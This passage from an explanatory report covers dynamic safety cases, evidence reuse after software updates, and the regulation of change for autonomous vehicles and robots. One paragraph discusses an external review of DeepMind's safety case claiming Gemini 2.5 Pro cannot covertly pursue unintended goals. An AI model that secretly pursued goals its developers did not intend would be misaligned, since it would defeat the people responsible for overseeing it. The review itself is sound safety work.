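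| Safeguard works | 24 of 32, or 75% | 30 of 42, or 71% |
| Line is hidden | 5% | 6.7% |
| Probability of leaving the side of the runway | 0.000016 | 0.000024 |
| Risk category | Low | Low |

The risk has risen by a factor of about 1.49, but a manager who looks only at the category would see no change. In the next step, the operator also delays emergency braking. The probability rises to 0.00024, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved level, although there may have been no accidents. Denney and Pai recommend tracking this ratio over time because its trend can reveal drift before the category changes.

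Ten operations are too few to establish the first increase. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would fail four or more times in about 22% of samples that size. The example also counts the six operations without a failure as successes. If the line was visible in those six and nobody needed the safeguard, then the safeguard failed all four times it was needed, and the estimate should be 24 of 36, or 67%. The delivery company could make the same mistake by counting every quiet hour as a success for its helpers.

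Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt precise probabilities for rare events, and they see the ratio as a step towards avoiding this problem. Their software so far carries only average values through the calculation, so it doesn't show how uncertain the resulting risk estimate is.

### Rebuilding the argument after a change

Once engineers know that a claim has lost its support, they have to repair the argument. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that connects this repair to the original design work. It has three phases:

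- During design, engineers build a mathematical model of the system and use formal verification, which checks every behaviour the model allows. Software turns the results into a safety argument, and engineers label the claims that depend on conditions in operation.
- During operation, monitors watch those conditions. If one fails, or if confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, the framework reopens the claim.
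- After an update or a persistent alarm, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers renew the evidence for the last two groups, with priorities based on cost and importance to safety.

The case study is an imaginary robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down when radiation passes one limit, and stops and waits for recovery above a higher one. One verification tool confirmed that the model of the robot's safety controller is deterministic and can never get stuck. Another tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties PRISM checks, a plug-in reruns the checks and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument.

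So far the researchers have built only the design phase. They still link the first tool's results and add the monitoring labels by hand, and they leave the monitors and most of the repair process to future work. The case study therefore shows that software can keep an argument consistent with a changing model, but it doesn't test whether the framework would notice a change in a real robot's surroundings.

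It also contains an example of what automation can miss. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down, but the printed formula requires only that the robot be in its slow mode at some point while radiation is at that level. A robot that failed to slow down at the first warning but did so at the second would pass. A separate check on speed commands covers part of this gap, but the plug-in would still reproduce the mismatch alongside a new result after every change.

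Collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories, may be an easier place to start, because a sensor can check a force limit and pavements offer few indicators as clear. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) draw indicators from the standards for these robots and examine how far engineers can monitor, assess and update the safety case for features such as force and speed limits. They also propose a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its workplace, to reduce uncertainty. They observe that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

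### The same pattern for general AI systems

Developers of general AI systems also update their products often, and the companies that build on those products may not control when. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers safety case templates, including a "continuous-evolution pattern" for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The pattern supports this claim with a formal procedure for changes and rollbacks, tests that find no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version, safety performance indicators within preset limits, and a record of who approved the revised case.

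The comparison with the previous version has two weaknesses. First, a small test can fail to detect a large deterioration. If the old model misses 3 kerbs in 300 and the new one misses 6, the difference is not statistically significant, although the miss rate may have doubled. A safer approach, which Lee and colleagues use in another of their patterns, is to require evidence that any deterioration is smaller than a stated margin. Second, small losses can compound. Ten updates that each raise the miss rate by 5% raise it by 63% in total, so the company should compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

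Lee and colleagues state that dynamic safety cases will be hard to maintain at scale. Live data can arrive faster than people can assess it, revising arguments automatically takes a lot of computing, and the field lacks common standards and tools. Their case study, an AI system that reviews government tenders, uses a different pattern, so it does not test the continuous-evolution pattern.

### Late alarms and weak signals

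Safety engineers call a count of accidents a lagging indicator because it rises only after someone has been hurt. A leading indicator, such as the number of times a guard had to brake, is meant to give an earlier warning. UL 4600 does not allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

An early indicator must also measure the relevant hazard. In 2007 a panel criticised the oil company BP for relying on lagging indicators, such as injuries that kept employees off work. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, replied that the problem with that indicator was what it measured, not its lag. Injuries at work include many slips and falls, so even an instant count would reveal little about a corroding pipe. Similarly, the delivery company could track complaints about blocked pavements hour by hour and learn nothing about its kerb detector.

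Another problem is that rare events take a long time to accumulate. With a trigger set 10% above the expected rate, a company that expects 100 independent events will get a false alarm about 15% of the time. To reduce false alarms to 5% and still have an even chance of detecting a real 10% increase, it needs to wait until it expects about 270 events. Missed detections may reach that number within days, but accidents would take nearly 70 years at four a year, the fleet's original rate at red kerbs.

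Companies therefore need leading indicators, and they need to check that these predict harm. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways a set of indicators could fail, including warnings that leave too little time to respond. They propose "meta-indicators" that monitor the indicators. One meta-indicator flags any loss that occurs without an earlier breach lower in the safety case. If a robot rolls into the road while every indicator is within its threshold, the company learns that both its robot and its set of indicators are flawed. It learns this only after the accident, so it should apply the same test to near misses.

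### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

None of these measures corrects an argument that was wrong from the start. If the company tests only grey kerbs, it will just add new grey-kerb results to the live safety case after every update.

The main reply is to search deliberately for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as a video of a robot hitting someone in a crowd. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the camera can't count the whole crowd. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the reasoning, for instance because accurate crowd counts from tests with adults don't establish that the robots are safe on a street with a primary school.

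*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes the search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, central to building a safety case. It also recommends writing counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under this approach, a case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Developers also need a way to investigate defeaters that appear after release, starting with the most important.

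Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried the approach on another organisation's work. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of its argument was that such harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found one in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had hidden anything. The update had passed through a privileged channel, and ordinary controls had failed to stop it. The weakness was in the safety case's reasoning, so more test results for the model would not have exposed it.

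The review is good evidence that outsiders can find flaws a developer has missed, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The review took six people about four person-months, which is far too slow for a company that updates its software every few weeks. Another risk is superficial defeaters, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns can make a case look more rigorous than it is. The paper recommends recording why engineers dismissed each defeater and what they assumed in doing so. The delivery company could then reopen only the defeaters it had dismissed on assumptions that an update has changed, and keep the full outside review for new cities, new tasks and accidents that no indicator predicted.

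## How much earlier evidence counts after a change

When the delivery company installs a new perception model, change (c), it has a long safety record for the old model and none for the new one. It can't simply transfer the record, because the new model may fail where the old one succeeded. But the old record should still count for something, because both models drive the same robots on the same streets and engineers usually build a new model to correct the old one's faults. How much it counts matters a lot in practice, because building a new record takes a very long time.

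### Eleven and a half million kilometres

Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicles collide no more than once in 3.85 million km, a figure that Simon Burton, then at Bosch, based on German crash statistics. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of having none in n kilometres is

P(no collisions) = e^(−λn)

This probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n kilometres without a collision, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would have given less than a 5% chance of no collisions. Showing with this confidence that the rate is below one collision per 3.85 million km takes about 11.5 million km without a collision. Burton gives 11.6 million in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020).

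A fleet is likely to pass this test only if its collision rate is well below the target. A fleet that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of covering the distance without a collision. At half the target rate the chance would be 22%, and at a tenth of it 74%. One collision would not refute the claim, but it would raise the required distance to about 18 million km.

Measuring the rate of a rarer event takes more driving. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2016 that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate an acceptable rate of deaths. Fleets have grown since then. To support a rate of one death in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles (480 million km) of driving without a death. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 100 km a day, would take about four and a half years to cover that distance,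 and its software would change many times in that period.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/n rule has four premises:

- The software stays the same.
- The conditions stay the same, both during the test and afterwards.
- Each kilometre is a separate test, independent of the others.
- The company learns about every collision.

The third premise is easy to overlook when the fleet is large. A thousand robots can cover 350,000 km in one dry week, but all of that driving takes place in one week's weather. If wet leaves cause most collisions, those kilometres are much weaker evidence than the same distance spread over a year.

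The effect of missing reports is easier to predict. If the company hears about only half of its collisions, it needs twice the distance without a reported collision, 23 million km, to support the same claim.

Reports can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If only 100 of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed 2% of the dangers, but a log that records only "four errors" would make it look excellent. They show that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

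If a robot brakes and nobody is hurt, it is hard to tell later whether the braking prevented an accident or was unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends partly on the simulation they use.

### A new version every week

The 3,000 robotaxis together cover 300,000 km a day, so they need about 38 days to reach 11.5 million km. If the operator releases new software every week, each version covers only 2.1 million km. A week without a collision supports a claim of no more than one collision per 700,000 km, which is five and a half times the target rate.

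The fleet of 1,000 delivery robots would take longer to meet the same target, more than seven months if each robot covers 50 km a day. A version replaced after a week would cover 350,000 km, enough to support a claim of one collision in 117,000 km.

If the robotaxi operator adds up ten weeks without a collision, the total of 21 million km is good evidence about the average safety of the ten versions. But passengers ride with the latest version, which has driven only 2.1 million km. It could still be five times worse than the target, even if the previous nine were excellent.

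Burton's post concludes that test driving would have to start again after every change to the function or its environment. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to justify weekly updates by driving, even updates that fix known dangers. Engineers therefore need grounds for keeping some of the earlier evidence.

### Finding out what the new model has changed

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical machines, provides a reasonable starting point with its rule that, after a material change, nobody may presume evidence from the old configuration is valid for the new one. The company then has to justify whatever evidence it keeps.

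When a company installs a new perception model in its vehicles, the impact analysis that functional safety standards already require lets it keep using its earlier brake test results, because the brakes haven't changed. It can't keep using its earlier collision record for that reason, because collisions depend on both perception and brakes.

For the affected parts, regression tests can reuse old inputs even though the old results no longer apply. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, gives a practical way to do this. BMW's engineers record the raw sensor data and the true positions of objects during test-track experiments, so they can feed the recordings to each new software version without repeating the experiments. The delivery company could do the same with every kerb its cameras have filmed. However, the footage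 doesn't change with the new model's decisions, so if the model would have steered the robot further left, the footage won't show what the camera would have seen from there.

Engineers learn more by running the old and new models on the same recordings. Suppose the old model misses 30 kerbs out of 10,000 and the new one misses 20. If each model was tested on different kerbs, this is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 10% of the time. If they were tested on the same kerbs and both missed the same 12, then the old model alone missed 18 and the new model alone missed eight. Equally good models would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one only about 4% of the time, so the same totals are stronger evidence of improvement.

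The engineers should also look at the eight kerbs that the model newly misses. If all eight are red, the model has improved on average but become more dangerous in any city that paints its kerbs red.

### Combining two beliefs

Suppose these comparisons leave the company 90% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one, and that it is 95% sure the old one met the target. If both beliefs are true, the new model meets the target as well. The claim can fail only if at least one of them is false. In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so they add up:

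P(new model meets the target) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85

This bound doesn't require the beliefs to be independent. If they were independent, the result would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the company's cautious figure is only slightly lower.

Doubts add up over successive updates. If the company compares each version only with the previous one and is 90% sure each time, the guaranteed belief falls to 45% after five updates and to zero after ten. If it is 99% sure each time, the guaranteed belief is still 85% after ten. This is another reason to compare each version with the original as well, because a direct comparison after ten updates involves one doubt instead of ten.

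The bound uses old evidence only through the belief about the old model. It also leaves out any driving the new model has done since its release. To include that driving, the company needs a way to update beliefs with data.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a degree of belief to every possible failure rate, and revises it using Bayes' rule as data arrive. The conclusion depends on the prior, and few engineers could defend an exact prior for a new perception model.

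Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the least favourable result across every prior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this to joint beliefs about the failure rates before and after a change, such as a new software version or a new environment. It also allows for records with a few failures.

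Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the approach to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city, with the same software. They want to show that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. They start with three beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
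- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer.

The table shows one unfavourable prior that satisfies all three. To update it, the analyst multiplies each belief by the probability of a clean record in that case, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Prior belief | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Belief after 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
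|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 85% |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

The car meets the summer target in the top two rows, so this prior gives 85% confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a minimum of about 90%, up from 84% without the winter evidence. The 90% figure can't be the minimum for the three stated beliefs, because the prior in the table satisfies them and gives less. The paper omits the proof, so the figure may depend on a further condition. Their estimate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

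Their broader conclusion, that old evidence helps only up to a point, is sound. In the third row, the car is perfect in winter and unsafe in summer, and no amount of clean winter driving makes that possibility less likely. With this prior, 10,000 clean winter scenarios would lower confidence to 76%, because a perfect winter record fits the third row better than the first. Similarly, if the delivery company has millions of clean kilometres with the old model but slightly suspects that the new one has a weakness of its own, only tests of the new model can reduce that suspicion.

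The company can limit the danger while it collects those tests by releasing the new perception model in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for doing this, using conservative predictions to decide how far each stage may go. Suppose the new model has one collision per 385,000 km, ten times the target rate. If all 1,000 robots used it for a week, the chance of at least one collision would be 60%, compared with about 2% if only 20 robots used it. Those 20 robots would cover only 7,000 km that week, which is too little to show that the collision rate is low but may be enough to reveal a rise in missed kerbs or emergency stops.

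### BMW's three sensors

Another way to reduce the test driving needed is to design the vehicle so that engineers can test its parts separately. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian.

In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. To allow for luck, the engineers add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is approximately

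(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. Engineers who tested the car as a whole would need about that many encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. BMW's framework rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that the design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving grows as the target gets stricter. In another example from the framework, a car has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car may fail to avoid it at most five times in 10 million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 2 million trials without a failure. If the car has three equally good, independent sensors, each is allowed to miss the stopped car about once in 2,450 trials. Showing that takes only about 2,450 such trials, or 800 times fewer.

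All of this depends on the sensors not failing together. BMW's engineers support that assumption by using sensors that work on different physical principles and training their software on separate datasets. They also check the shared training tools for errors, and assume that the simple vote-counting program works as specified. Some common causes of failure remain. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

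Even a rare common cause can remove most of the benefit. If two sensors fail together for a shared reason in one encounter out of 10,000, the car's failure rate is ten times the estimate. The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because they have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. To show by testing alone that joint failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, the engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without one. The design needs less data only because the engineers rely instead on an engineering argument that the sensors fail independently.

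Under the framework, engineers should therefore model shared causes explicitly and look for them with planned experiments. One example uses simulated data to compare two ways of testing four factors that might shorten a sensor's range. Changing one factor at a time took 100 runs and identified two factors that mattered. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 runs and also found a third, whose effect depended on the car's speed. Similarly, the delivery robots might detect a kerb that is red or one that is wet, but miss one that is both.

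A design with separate channels also helps after change (c). If the robots had three independent kerb detectors, a new camera model would require new measurements for the camera, but the results for the other two detectors would still count. The engineers would have to check again that the detectors were independent. For instance, if they had used the laser's output to label the new camera images, the camera could have learned to miss the same kerbs as the laser.

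### Choosing which tests to repeat

Tests take time even in a simulator. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) examines a set of 224 simulated tests for two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The tests covered seven vehicles and 22 driving scenarios, and a full run took 59 hours. Optional updates add to the work, because if drivers can accept or refuse each of ten updates, there are 1,024 possible software combinations. The delivery company avoids this problem by deciding which software runs on its robots.

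After a software update, the CRISP method first runs the tests that the old software passed by the smallest margins. If a car must stay 20 metres behind the one in front and the smallest gap in a test was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres. CRISP can also skip tests. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the others.

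Bombarda and colleagues tried CRISP on five updates, each of which made some tests fail. The table gives the results for the setting that skipped the most tests.

| Update | Tests that failed | Time saved | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control uses only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 4 of 15 hours | 15% |
| Cruise control follows at 10 metres instead of 20 and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 4 of 15 hours | 4% |
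| Lane keeping uses only 10% of its steering range | 33 of 91 | 3 of 9.5 hours | 18% |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 3 of 9.5 hours | 68% |
| Lane keeping underestimates the bends ahead | 7 of 91 | 3 of 9.5 hours | 0% |

Reordering tests is less risky than skipping some, because every test still runs. CRISP averaged 0.74 and the best existing method 0.69 on a scale where higher scores mean that failures appear earlier and a random order scores about 0.5. But the existing method found its first failure sooner, after an average of 1.6 tests compared with 3 for CRISP. This difference came entirely from the two cruise-control updates, since both methods found a failure with their first test on all three lane-keeping updates.

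The 68% in the fourth row is a reason to be cautious about skipping tests. Bombarda and colleagues explain that CRISP works best if an update preserves the link between a test's old margin and the new behaviour, and if different vehicles behave alike. A small delay in the delivery robots' braking would probably meet the first condition, since the stops that were already tightest would fail first. A new perception model might not meet it, because it could rely on colour and miss a kerb that the old model easily recognised from its shadow. None of the five updates in the study changed a learned model.

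The tests CRISP selects are also poor evidence of the failure rate on the street, because it picks difficult cases. If they all pass, the company has learned that the update probably didn't break anything obvious, but it still needs the comparison on ordinary recordings to argue that the new model is no worse.

### A measured recall of 99.5%

These comparisons all depend on test data, which may be unreliable. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) point out that it is often unclear how much confidence a measurement such as recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) justifies in a safety argument. Suppose a kerb detector has a measured recall of 99.5%, and an adjustment for doubts about the evidence lowers this to 98.76%. The adjustment raises the miss rate from 0.5% to 1.24%, about two and a half times as many misses. If the detector must find at least 99% of kerbs, it no longer meets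 the requirement after the adjustment.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, work through such an adjustment for a network that recognises traffic signs. The network found 470 of the 480 construction-site signs in the test images, a recall of 98%. As in the earlier traffic-cone example, they convert this result into a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. Because 480 is a fairly small sample, the 95% range for the true recall extends down to 95.6%.

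The next doubt is whether the network is well calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Herd and Burton's degree of trust in the calibration is 0.995, so they multiply the belief and disbelief about recall by 0.995 and add the remainder to the uncertainty, which rises to about 0.01. The lower end of the range falls to 94%, and they recommend using no higher figure for safety purposes.

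The same step also accounts for how well the test images cover the conditions in which the system will operate, such as fog, darkness or a wet road. If the images cover 99% of the listed combinations, the lower end falls to 91%, and at 90% coverage it falls to 70%. Herd and Burton caution that these ranges express subjective trust, and that further experiments are needed to show how well they match the real statistical uncertainty. The method is therefore more useful for showing that a result is fragile than for replacing it with a precise figure.

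When the delivery company compares two perception models, it should apply the same adjustments to both, or the model with the less thorough analysis will look better. It should also check the list of conditions before trusting the coverage figure, because the calculation deducts nothing for conditions missing from the list, such as kerb colour.

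## Which changes reopen an approval

A company may need a new approval before it can release a new perception model, even if it has good evidence for the model. Where the law requires approval before sale, an authority approves a particular product, so somebody has to decide whether a changed product is still the one that was approved. Requiring a new approval for every small correction would leave known faults in use for months, but if no change required one, the approval would soon describe a product that no longer existed.

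### Four ways to regulate change

A frozen system must stay as it was when the authority approved it. The manufacturer may develop a new version, but the authority must approve it before release.

A change is approved in advance if the authority accepts it, and the tests that the changed product must pass, before the manufacturer makes the change.

A substantial modification is a change large enough to require a new assessment. Whether a change needs one depends on where the law sets the threshold and who applies it.

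Under continuous monitoring, the manufacturer must collect data after release and report problems. This can reveal dangers that arise while the product stays the same, though it doesn't permit the manufacturer to change anything. When a city paints its kerbs red, change (b), the robots and their software are still exactly what the authority approved, so rules about modified products don't apply. The authority will probably hear of the problem only through monitoring.

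### The UN rules of 24 June 2026

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules exist as two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because two international agreements govern vehicle regulation.

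Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In these markets an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the other members recognise the approval. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and it has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start that process, but may notify the UN that it cannot adopt the text. American and Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so those countries have no approval to reopen.

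According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers. A pavement robot is none of these, but the delivery company can still use the rules as a model.

An autonomous vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers must demonstrate this in a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They must also run a safety management system (the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control risk) and submit it to audits. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs mentions a safety policy, an organisational structure, training plans and communication channels.

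The safety case describes the vehicle, and the management system describes the organisation that will keep changing it, so an audit of the delivery company could catch a problem that an inspection of a robot would miss. For example, the auditor could ask who checks the safety case before a manager makes change (e), assigning more robots to each remote helper. If nobody does, the company's management system has a fault even though every robot works.

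After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Bennett Jones lists collisions, cyber incidents, emergency manoeuvres, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain as reportable. A manufacturer would have to report a robot that continued into snow it was not designed for, even if nobody was hurt. It might not have to report a failure to detect a red kerb if the robot stopped in time and the description of its domain does not mention colour.

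The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objects that the reporting thresholds are too broad. It says an injury that needs "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and a minor knock to a sensor could require a tow. The objection has some merit, because trivial reports can make serious ones harder to notice. But a robot that clips a pedestrian's ankle at walking pace has failed to detect a pedestrian, and its manufacturer should want to know why, even if the injury needs only a bandage.

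The rules also require a way to disable automated driving remotely and keep it off until someone restores the authorisation. This helps when an update has spread a flaw to a whole fleet, but 1,000 vehicles stopping at once can block crossings and ambulances. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### In force from late January, at the earliest

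Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of members as 62, so 13 would have to object to stop the regulation. So many objections are unlikely, since more than half of the members voted in June and all of those voted in favour. The usual delay of about a month after notification, which Bennett Jones mentions, doesn't apply to No. 185.

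Members of the 1998 agreement entered the other text in their Global Registry on the day of the vote, with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The first applications for approval may arrive before the official guidance on how to assess them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance. Assessors could use it, because a British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, found requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

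Which updates need a new review is also undecided. The working group's list for its next phase includes "system updates and thresholds", along with driving systems that consist of a single AI model. The group's draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### Is learning inside the vehicle forbidden?

Bennett Jones titles one of the requirements "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but then describes something weaker, the framework's assumption that the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time.

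If the rules prohibit such learning, a manufacturer cannot get any authority to approve a vehicle that does it, however good the evidence. If the rules were only written on the assumption that vehicles don't learn this way, the requirements may not cover one that does, and an authority would have to work out what else to demand.

Two documents suggest an assumption rather than a ban. The working group's list for the next phase includes "software parameter adaptation", so its members apparently consider the rules on some kinds of self-adjustment unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) records an industry paper that sought to clarify the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence", a phrase that fits an explanatory note better than a binding requirement. Neither is conclusive. The group could equally intend to relax a ban, and only the operative wording of No. 185 can settle this.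 Under either reading, a vehicle that learns as it drives has no clear route to approval in practice.

In 2022 OICA, the international association of carmakers, supported the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant to a vehicle's type approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In 2023 OICA presented a position paper on machine learning, and an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised it for describing the good practice of developing, testing and freezing software before deploying it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning*, 2023).

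### Sorting updates before release

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets the general procedure for software updates to vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. Before each release, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive the update, check that it is compatible with their current configuration, and assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved.

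If a software update affects a vehicle's approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may confirm the existing approval, extend it or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer records why the approval is unaffected and can release the update. Approved software carries an identification number that changes whenever an update leads to an extended or new approval, so an inspector can compare the number in a car with the one on file. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the old version or a safe state.

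The procedure relies on the manufacturer to assess changes correctly. If an engineer overlooks an effect on the brakes, as could easily happen with a camera repair like Volvo's, the authority will not know there was anything to check until an audit or an accident.

### Approval for a change that does not exist yet

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get permission for planned changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and once the FDA has authorised the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to allow this at the end of 2022. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

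The plan has three parts. Suppose the FDA regulated delivery robots, and the company wanted permission to retrain its kerb detector:

- The description of modifications sets out what may change. The company could propose to retrain the detector on new images of kerbs, with the same camera and the same task.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. One of its criteria might be that the new model misses no more than one red kerb in 2,000, which the company could show at 95% confidence with 6,000 representative red kerbs and no misses.
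- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together. If another planned change made the robots faster, the company would have to consider both, because a faster robot needs to detect the kerb sooner.

A model that fails the tests cannot be released under the plan. A change outside the description, such as replacing the camera with a laser scanner, would normally need a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

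The hard part is deciding how broad to make the description. Nobody would have listed "kerbs painted red" before a city painted them. "Retrain on kerbs of any new appearance" would have covered them, but the FDA would have had to judge tests for kerbs that neither it nor the company could foresee. A plan broad enough to cover surprises is harder to assess because its tests can only reflect what people knew when they wrote it.

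### Two European thresholds

Two EU laws define "substantial modification" differently. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act is less specific about what the description must contain.

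The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, probably covers pavement robots as they are. It treats an unplanned physical or digital change as a substantial modification if the change meets two conditions. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and the machine must need further protection as a result. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

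Suppose the company installs an unplanned perception model that misses more kerbs at night. Under the AI Act, this could be a substantial modification because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Under the Machinery Regulation, it might not be one if the existing kerb guard could handle the additional misses, but it would be if the company had to add a laser guard and connect it to the safety controls.

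The EU's Machinery Regulation also permits "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that a machine develops through learning, but sets limits on it. If a machine-learning system with such behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in the assessment. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

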